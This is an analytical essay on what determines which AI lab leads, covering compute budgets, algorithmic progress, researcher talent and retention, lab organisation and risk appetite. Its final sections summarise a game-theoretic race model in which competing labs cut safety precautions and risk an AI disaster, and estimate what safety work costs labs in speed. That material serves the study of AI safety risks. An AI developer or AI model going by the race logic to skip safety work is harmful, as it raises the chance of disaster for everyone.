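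In December 2026, Anthropic published unusually direct evidence on how much computing power matters. OpenAI had proposed that labs limit their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art.

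10²⁶ operations is a small number for a company of Anthropic's size. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, the chips it is estimated to have had at the end of 2025 could perform that many in a little over a day, or in two or three days in a slower 16-bit format. (No lab would put all its chips on one run, since they are of different kinds and in different places.) Ten runs of that size would take between 3% and 7% of a year's capacity, so most of Anthropic's compute must go to other things, and the size of its largest run is a poor guide to how much its researchers use.

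This explains how Kaplan could also call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning need a lot of it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs leaves room for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without making the statement false. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said disclosing the figures hurt the company competitively, and that Anthropic was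 using them to argue for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of its own models.

Kaplan's comparison of older models supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of ability, against 149 for o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in scores. This is evidence against the belief that progress comes from ever better pretraining. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't settle whether total compute decides who makes progress.

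### How much compute is a better method worth?

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put results from many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models of different ages. They estimated that, because of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell roughly sixfold each year. The compute used in leading training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so on these figures better methods contributed slightly more than extra computation.

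The sixfold rate can also be used to convert a lead in compute into time. OpenAI's estimated 46% lead over Anthropic in December 2025 was equivalent to about two and a half months of algorithmic progress. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, equivalent to about seven months. A lab could close either gap with one good idea, or fall behind by as much if it overlooked one.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A reader objected in a comment that two models drove the result, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both companies were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look like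 a dramatic improvement. If that is right, a company with inefficient methods can still get near the front for a while by spending heavily on compute.

Calculations like these usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had suggested that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed well-known improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimated that others described in the literature would reduce it by less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

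They found much of the missing gain by training transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs, they estimated that even an early transformer design had an advantage of about 350 times. The switch to transformers and a later correction to how developers balance model size against data together explain 88% of the gains the group could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a small lab that adopted it got only a fraction of the benefit that OpenAI got.

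The figure for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it weakens the case for treating methods and compute as separate advantages. In the usual model, ability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so a better algorithm always helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them.

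The benefit of a new method can depend on the scale at which it is used, but this probably matters less for comparisons between leading labs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, over which their scale changes little, and that scale therefore explains only a small part of the gains they see. Labs whose training runs are within a factor of three of each other should likewise get similar benefits from the same method, but a university working at a hundred-thousandth of their scale would not.

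### Scarce input or entry ticket?

Compute may be the scarce input for discovery, so that each extra chip raises a lab's chance of finding the next important method. Or a lab may need a certain amount to take part, but extra compute matters much less after that because success then depends on researchers' ideas and decisions.

The labs' behaviour supports the idea that computing power is scarce. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute and still puts most of its chips into research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Managers probably wouldn't spend this way if they thought they had enough compute for experiments. But they could be buying very small improvements, because even a slight chance of being first may be worth billions.

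Barnett's catalogue supports the view that an organisation needs a lot of computing power to compete, but that having the most does not guarantee a lead. The disappointing returns on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 support it too, as does Anthropic's advance of the state of the art in 2026, after it ended 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

A correlation between compute and breakthroughs would not show how much compute matters, because success also brings compute. ChatGPT brought OpenAI customers and investors, whose money paid for chips. Better evidence would come from labs whose compute changed for reasons unrelated to their research. SpaceXAI's decision to rent out Colossus 1 is a possible case, though a lab may rent out chips because its research is going badly. Limits on China's access to chips are another possible case. Meta greatly increased its AI lab's compute in late 2025,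 but it hired many new researchers at the same time, so an improvement could have come from either.

The labs' internal records would be even more useful. For each method it adopted, a lab could report the smallest experiment that showed the benefit and how long the idea had waited for chips. If most good ideas showed their value in runs that 1,000 H100s could handle, and few had to wait, compute would look like a minimum requirement for competing. If the benefit appeared only in runs a hundred times larger, or if researchers routinely dropped promising ideas for lack of chips, compute scarcity would be the better explanation.

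On present evidence, compute separates its five largest users from most other organisations much better than it separates them from one another. The top three differed by less than 1.5-fold in December 2025, with wide margins of error, which is too little to rank them confidently. Compute attracts so much attention partly because outsiders can check it, but that does not make it more important. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

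### Where the money comes from

Dafoe asked how quickly an organisation can buy the inputs it lacks. For compute, it has lately taken about three years or less, provided customers want what the organisation sells. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute then grew too. Anthropic could expand so fast because other companies had chips to rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

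That room for growth is limited. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and increase theirs fourfold a year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80% of the total, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry built new capacity. A latecomer would then find it much harder to catch up.

Cloud companies pay for most new AI computing capacity. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and took up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Some also borrow. In autumn 2025, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds and Meta sold $30 billion. The labs have long-term obligations too. Downing reports that Anthropic has $800 billion of chip contracts, nearly 12 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Compute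 took 58% of its revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the second. The chip designer Broadcom is backstopping one deal worth $63 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

A fall in funding would hurt some labs much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on rapid sales growth and on investors, and their contracts commit them to future payments even if sales fall short. Radar Digital has reported stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn through $45 billion in cash. Google and Meta can pay for research out of advertising profits, although their shareholders might demand cuts. Google could even gain, because DeepMind could use the chips that outside customers stopped renting.

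In a crisis, research would probably suffer before sales did. Anthropic earns enough from Claude to cover the cost of serving customers, so it could keep that business running and cut the larger share of compute that goes to research. It would survive as a company but be less likely to make the next breakthrough. Existing chips would still be available, however, and a lab with cash could rent them at lower prices. The most exposed labs would be those that had signed long contracts when prices were highest.

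## How much do researchers and their organisation decide?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has kept up with them with much less. The next breakthrough may therefore depend more on the researchers and how they work together. The labs' spending suggests that they think people matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on staff, about a third as much as it spent on compute. But talent is much harder to measure than compute, and all the usual measures leave out something important.

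### What do the usual measures of talent miss?

Headcount is the simplest measure. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 when it planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Many of these people don't do research. Sales and related work was the largest category in the job advertisements Epoch AI studied at both companies. Comparisons with Google DeepMind are even harder because, as Epoch AI points out, many OpenAI employees do support work that Google gives to staff outside its AI division.

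Zeki Data, a British company, produced a narrower count, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, although it may miss people with no public profile, and it counts a brilliant researcher the same as a mediocre one.

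Headcount also leaves out the work that AI models do. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. But the better such systems get, the more easily a lab can use computing power to do research, and the less accurate headcount will be as a measure of its research capacity.

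Other measures track who stays and who leaves. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated how many employees each lab had kept. Fortune (2025) says the figures cover people hired in the previous two years, but TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. If TechRepublic is right, the figures describe a much earlier group of recruits.

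| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | 152% | 97% | 27% | – | Nolan |
| Research and engineering hires per departure | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) | Nolan |
| Share of recent DeepMind leavers who joined | 25% | 14% | – | 21% | Nolan |
| Employees retained | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% | TechRepublic |

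Anthropic comes first on every row, but some of its lead comes from its size and growth. A fast-growing lab has many hires per departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate, while a lab that has stopped growing has exactly one hire per departure. To correct roughly for this, if Anthropic and OpenAI both grew at their average rates in 2025, departures came to about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's. Anthropic still looks better at keeping people, but by a factor of three instead of four.

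The retention figures need similar care because Anthropic was tiny before 2023. If it had hired 150 people by then, its lead of two percentage points over DeepMind would amount to three people.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Differences in size can distort this kind of ratio too. Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2% of each move to the other lab. The larger lab loses 60 engineers and gains ten, a ratio of six to one, although everyone was equally likely to move.

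DeepMind probably gained specialists in language and multimodal models over the past year, though they became a smaller share of its staff. In Zeki's data, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and only 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan describes as a net loss. These percentages can mislead because DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left.

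No count can show whether the 19 were better than the 31. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. A lab's past breakthroughs are weaker evidence about its future once the people who made them work for its competitors.

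High average pay may reflect investors' enthusiasm more than the quality of the staff, even though companies should pay more for better people. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $106,920 a month. OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Much of this is stock, whose value depends on the share price. Stock awards accounted for almost three-quarters of the increase in Anthropic's staff costs in the first half of 2026.

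Citations per author, on which OpenAI led in 2023, are some evidence of quality. But they favour work done years ago, often at another employer, and leave out whatever a lab keeps secret.

### What happens when a star disappears?

None of these measures can show how much a star researcher contributes, because good labs attract good people. To avoid this problem, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied what happened when a star died. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), they followed more than 5,000 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly or prematurely while still active. They compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborator had lived. The deaths were unrelated to how well the co-authors' research was going, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the loss.

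The co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The drop was larger for those working on topics close to the star's, while physical closeness mattered less. This suggests that the co-authors had relied more on the star's ideas than on day-to-day help.

An effect of 5% to 8% is real but modest, and it leaves out the star's own work, which may have been worth much more. Unlike a death, a resignation can also help a direct competitor. When Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, OpenAI gained a researcher and whatever he remembered of Google's methods.

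In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied the deaths of 452 star scientists. After a star died, former collaborators published much less in the star's field, but outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. So a dominant figure can help close colleagues and still keep new ideas out of a field. A lab organised around one famous researcher may face the same trade-off.

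Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how losing scientists and losing facilities affected university departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German and Austrian universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals lasted for decades. This is some of the best evidence that people matter more than equipment, but it comes from a time when a physicist or chemist could do important work with cheap apparatus, which would not have been enough to train GPT-3.

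In *Star Scientists and Institutional Transformation* (1996), Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby found that biotechnology firms tended to appear where and when leading genetics researchers were publishing. For an average firm, five papers written jointly by its own scientists and an academic star were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Working with the stars at the laboratory bench seemed to be important, since few other people knew the new techniques.

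That last point fits AI well, because much of what it takes to train a leading model is unpublished know-how. But these are correlations, and stars could choose which firms to work with and would have had good reason to choose promising ones. The 860 extra employees are therefore probably an overestimate of the stars' effect.

### Meta's attempt to buy a research team

In 2025 Meta came close to testing whether money could buy the talent for a breakthrough. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Mark Zuckerberg then often made offers himself to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple.

 

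According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the salaries Meta offered his staff because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented employees whom Meta had not targeted.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could get that much. Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, was reportedly worth over $200 million. Meta also hired a group of OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new lab's chief scientist.

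Some recruits didn't stay long. At least two went back to OpenAI within weeks. In 2026, OpenAI hired a prominent researcher from the new lab, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. Kabir mentions a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion who left in September after a year. This is probably Andrew Tulloch, who had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. (Meta disputed earlier reports of what it had offered Tulloch.)

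Meta also kept hiring. Luke Metz joined in August 2026, after leaving OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and then returning to OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). He would appear three times in a tally of moves between labs.

In October 2026, about 16 months after the drive began, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. It claimed they were the best available at some AI agent tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its index of general ability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder's score may understate what Meta could do, because it does not cover the Full version, but Meta had not clearly taken the lead on general ability.

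This is good evidence that a rich company can't buy its way to the front within about a year by hiring stars, but much weaker evidence about how much the stars helped. Meta also increased its lab's compute, replaced its leaders, reorganised its teams and cut about 600 AI jobs at the same time. Perhaps the recruits helped a great deal and the upheaval cancelled out some of the benefit, or perhaps most of the improvement came from the extra chips. Nobody knows how good Meta's 2026 models would have been without the new staff. Separating these effects would require comparing several labs that gained only researchers with several that gained only chips.

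### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek took nearly the opposite approach to hiring. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, studied the 223 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half of those whose careers they could trace had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. Thirty-one worked on all five papers, which suggests a stable core team.

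Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States could no longer assume that the best researchers would come to it. The more useful lesson for a forecaster is that a list of famous researchers would have missed DeepSeek. But an author list does not show who had the important ideas, and DeepSeek had chips as well as talent. The hedge fund behind it had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began, a supply that few young research teams could match.

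DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has credited the way the company works for its results. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that researchers chose their own problems and could use the company's chips without asking for approval. One young researcher's personal interest led to multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text. Once the idea looked promising, DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. Founders tend to describe their companies flatteringly, but DeepSeek's later models do depend on this method.

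### Small groups and big discoveries

Liang's account resembles what the sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth found in biomedicine. With Ellen Jane Hollingsworth and other colleagues, he studied about 290 major discoveries made in Britain, France, Germany and the United States in the 20th century. They identified the discoveries mainly through scientific prizes. Most research organisations made none or very few. The ones that made several were usually small and gave researchers a lot of independence. They brought together people from different fields who talked often, under leaders who could recognise a promising direction and recruit for it. The Rockefeller Institute in New York was the outstanding example. Large universities with separate departments and many layers of management made fewer major discoveries for their size.

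Hollingsworth's comparison includes organisations that failed, which makes it more useful than a collection of success stories. But success also brings independence, because funders are less likely to interfere with an institute that keeps winning Nobel Prizes. And a researcher who knows an institute succeeded may more readily see its leaders as visionary.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked for a similar pattern in much larger data. Their *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019) covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a measure called the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a piece of work:

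D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the sources. A score near 1 means the work has replaced what came before it, and a score near −1 means it has drawn attention to its sources. As teams grew from one member to 50, the typical paper fell by 70 percentiles in disruptiveness. Large teams were more likely to develop existing ideas.

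Important work can score low. A 1995 paper on producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, scored −0.58, although the achievement won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3 was a similar advance, because OpenAI made a known design work at a scale nobody had tried.

The index also tends to fall when later papers have longer reference lists, even if the work being scored is just as original. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both the work and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources, so that D is 0.4. If ten of those 60 papers had longer reference lists that included one of the older sources, D would be 0.2. Reference lists have been getting longer. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli took this into account in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025) and found that team size made very little difference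 to disruptiveness, and that above about eight authors larger teams scored slightly higher. Another problem, found by Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), is that papers can get the highest possible score by mistake if their references are missing from a database.

These criticisms leave the claim that small teams are more disruptive too uncertain to use for ranking labs. AI's history offers some support, since AlexNet had three authors and the transformer paper had eight, while o1 had more than 200. But later papers have more authors partly because the work needs more engineering, and the small team that invented the transformer worked inside a very large company.

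### When one experiment needs thousands of chips

Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute could follow their own ideas without taking much from their colleagues, but a big experiment in a leading AI lab uses chips that other people want. David Luan, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google, compared the two companies in a 2024 podcast interview, *Why Google Failed to Make GPT-3*. He said Google's researchers had individual credits for computing time, so anyone who wanted a very large training run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI's managers concentrated chips on a few projects. Luan was running a competing start-up by then, but his account fits what happened. Google's system helped a small group invent the transformer, and concentrating chips helped OpenAI build GPT-3.

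How much independence a lab can give its researchers therefore depends on how many chips a useful experiment needs. Anthropic had perhaps 790,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. If it had set aside half of them for researchers' own ideas, about 400 groups could each have used 1,000 at once, which is roughly what Barnett expects the median new pretraining method to need by 2028. If each experiment needed 50,000, only seven or eight groups could have worked at a time, and managers would have had to choose among their ideas. Hollingsworth's findings probably apply quite well if experiments need 1,000 chips and poorly if they need 50,000, when the judgement of the few people who allocate chips matters most.

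Google DeepMind now directs its research more centrally. Five current and former staff told Nolan that the lab had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, its main family of models, at the expense of open-ended research. It has also reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors, many of them to Gemini projects. The five accounts are weak evidence about a lab with thousands of staff, but if they are right, DeepMind has become less likely to invent an unexpected method and more likely to scale up a known one quickly.

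## Does a willingness to take risks help?

DeepMind's closer focus on Gemini makes its research safer in one sense, because attempts to improve a working product rarely fail completely. Labs differ in their risk appetite, meaning their willingness to accept a chance of failure, financial loss or harm to make an advance. A lab takes a technical risk when it spends chips and researchers' time on an unproven idea. It takes a financial risk when it commits more money than it can easily lose. It risks harming others when it trains or releases a model that could misbehave or help criminals.

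A lab can take risks in some areas but not others. In 2019 OpenAI was betting on ever larger language models, but it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. Meta took a large financial risk in 2025 by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, but it was trying to build the same general kind of model as its competitors.

### When only first place counts

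In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the Stanford organisation theorist James March explained why technical boldness can help. In his model, each organisation's performance depends partly on luck, and only the best performer wins. An organisation of average ability gains nothing from more variable results when it has one competitor, but it does gain when it has several, because an ordinary result will almost never beat them all. As the number of competitors grows, the spread of an organisation's results matters more and their average matters less.

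Suppose nine cautious labs each score 6 or 4 with equal chance, while a bold lab scores 8 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 2. The bold lab's average is only 3.8, against 5 for the others, but it comes first 30% of the time. A tenth cautious lab would come first 10% of the time if ties were settled at random. Against only one cautious lab, the bold lab would still win 30% of the time, but a second cautious lab would win 50%. With these numbers, boldness improves a lab's chance of coming first only when it has at least three competitors.

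If all ten labs were bold, each would again have a 10% chance of winning. But the chance that at least one scored 8 would be 97% if they backed unrelated ideas, and only 30% if they all backed the same one. Boldness can therefore benefit a field even when it doesn't help the average lab.

Real labs can also copy each other, which March's contest does not allow. DeepSeek had great success with reasoning models four months after OpenAI showed that they worked. Greater rewards for coming second weaken the case for a gamble that usually fails. Boldness should matter more in forecasting who will invent a method than in forecasting who will have the best products a year later.

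Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found similar behaviour among real scientists. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), they compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones who relied on the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute funds scientists for five years, lets them choose their topics and is forgiving at the first review. The government grants they studied were for specific projects, and researchers who failed early struggled to renew them. Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work.

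The scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more technical risks. But the Hughes institute also gave them more money, and it is good at spotting people about to do important work. Azoulay and his colleagues used early-career prize winners as a comparison group to reduce the effect of this selection, but they could not remove the effect of the extra money. For AI, the study is modest evidence in favour of places where researchers can survive a failed project.

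### Why a rich company may hold back

A large company can afford more failed projects than a start-up, but it may have less reason to try. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. For example, a company that earns $10 billion a year from a product would gain only $2 billion a year from an invention that earned $12 billion but made the old product worthless, whereas a newcomer would gain all $12 billion.

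Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the comparison changes if a newcomer will make the invention anyway. Suppose competition would then cut the old company's profit to $4 billion and leave the newcomer with $5 billion. The old company would gain $8 billion by making the invention first, while the newcomer would gain only $5 billion. A year later Jennifer Reinganum showed that the replacement effect can still outweigh this incentive when nobody knows how long a radical invention will take, since every year of delay is another year of the old profits.

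Clayton Christensen gave a different reason in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which drew heavily on the history of disk drives. He argued that well-run companies listen to their best customers, who have no use for a new technology that is still worse at what they need. Newcomers sell it to other customers, improve it and eventually take the main market. But when Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of his examples, they found that only seven fitted all the main parts of the theory. Mitsuru Igami (2017) used a statistical model to re-examine disk drives and found that established makers had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to act first. Fear of damaging their own sales still explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups. This is good evidence that the replacement effect can be large, at least in one industry.

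Google's handling of chatbots looks like a clear example of a company avoiding a risk to its existing business. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in 2021, but before ChatGPT came out it gave the public only a limited trial of LaMDA. Noam Shazeer, who had worked on chatbots at Google, left in 2021 to start a company that would release one. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements.

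But Google also had a reputation to lose. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because people trust its answers. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Either fear of harm or fear of losing search revenue would have led Google to wait, so the delay alone cannot show which mattered more. Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release, although chatbots still made things up and search was as profitable as ever. This fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument, because Google could no longer keep things as they were once a competitor had entered. It also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had got the public used to chatbots' mistakes.

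Google's caution kept it from releasing the first widely used chatbot, but it remained among the leading labs. The technology columnist Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google recovered from its late start, perhaps even took the lead for a while, and then fell behind again. Siegler suggests that internal politics and a lack of focus caused the second slip, and neither has much to do with risk.

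OpenAI had no search business to protect when it decided to build GPT-3. The bet on scale was bold because many researchers thought larger language models would soon stop improving, and OpenAI had to raise outside money to pay for the chips, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI's scaling laws made the bet better informed than it looked from outside, and part of the boldness was in trusting its own measurements when others did not. But the scaling laws could not predict what a larger model would be able to do.

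Inflection AI took a big risk and failed. The start-up raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal chatbot and one of the world's largest clusters of H100 chips. Within a year, its leaders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft.

### A model of the race

Risking harm is different, because a lab that does so may gain an advantage while much of the harm would fall on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

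A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. How much corner-cutting helps depends on *μ*. When *μ* is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

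Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team would do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk of disaster costs it *ε*. The two effects balance when

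s = μ / (en)

with *s* never going above 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety, and a larger *μ* means more.

When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, since they need it to have any chance. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

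| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about where they stand in the race. This counts against better public rankings of labs, although the model leaves out the regulators and customers who could use such rankings to demand more safety. With five teams that know nothing about their standing, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

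Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four others.

The most capable team wins in all three equilibria. This result gets less attention, though it matters most for predicting a winner. The teams all cut corners in response to each other, so recklessness makes the race more dangerous without changing who comes first.

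However, a team that refused to cut safety when the others did would be less likely to win. In a race between five teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 that know nothing about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 20% chance of winning. If one of them insisted on complete safety while the others stayed at 0.4, its chance would fall to about 3%. This assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If safety slows a team less than that, the cautious team's handicap is smaller and may disappear.

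### Does caution cost speed?

The model's winning condition, *c − s*, assumes that safety work reduces a team's chance of winning, but the model doesn't test this. Dafoe later cited the model when warning that races make unsafe AI more likely, but said only that safety work "is plausibly time and resource intensive".

Some of the slowdown from safety work is easy to see. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026. Giving up that share would put a lab about two weeks behind if algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Safety work also takes researchers' time, and a lab may fall further behind by avoiding methods that make a model harder to monitor. Even if the total effect were several times larger, it would be smaller than the differences in compute between some leading labs.

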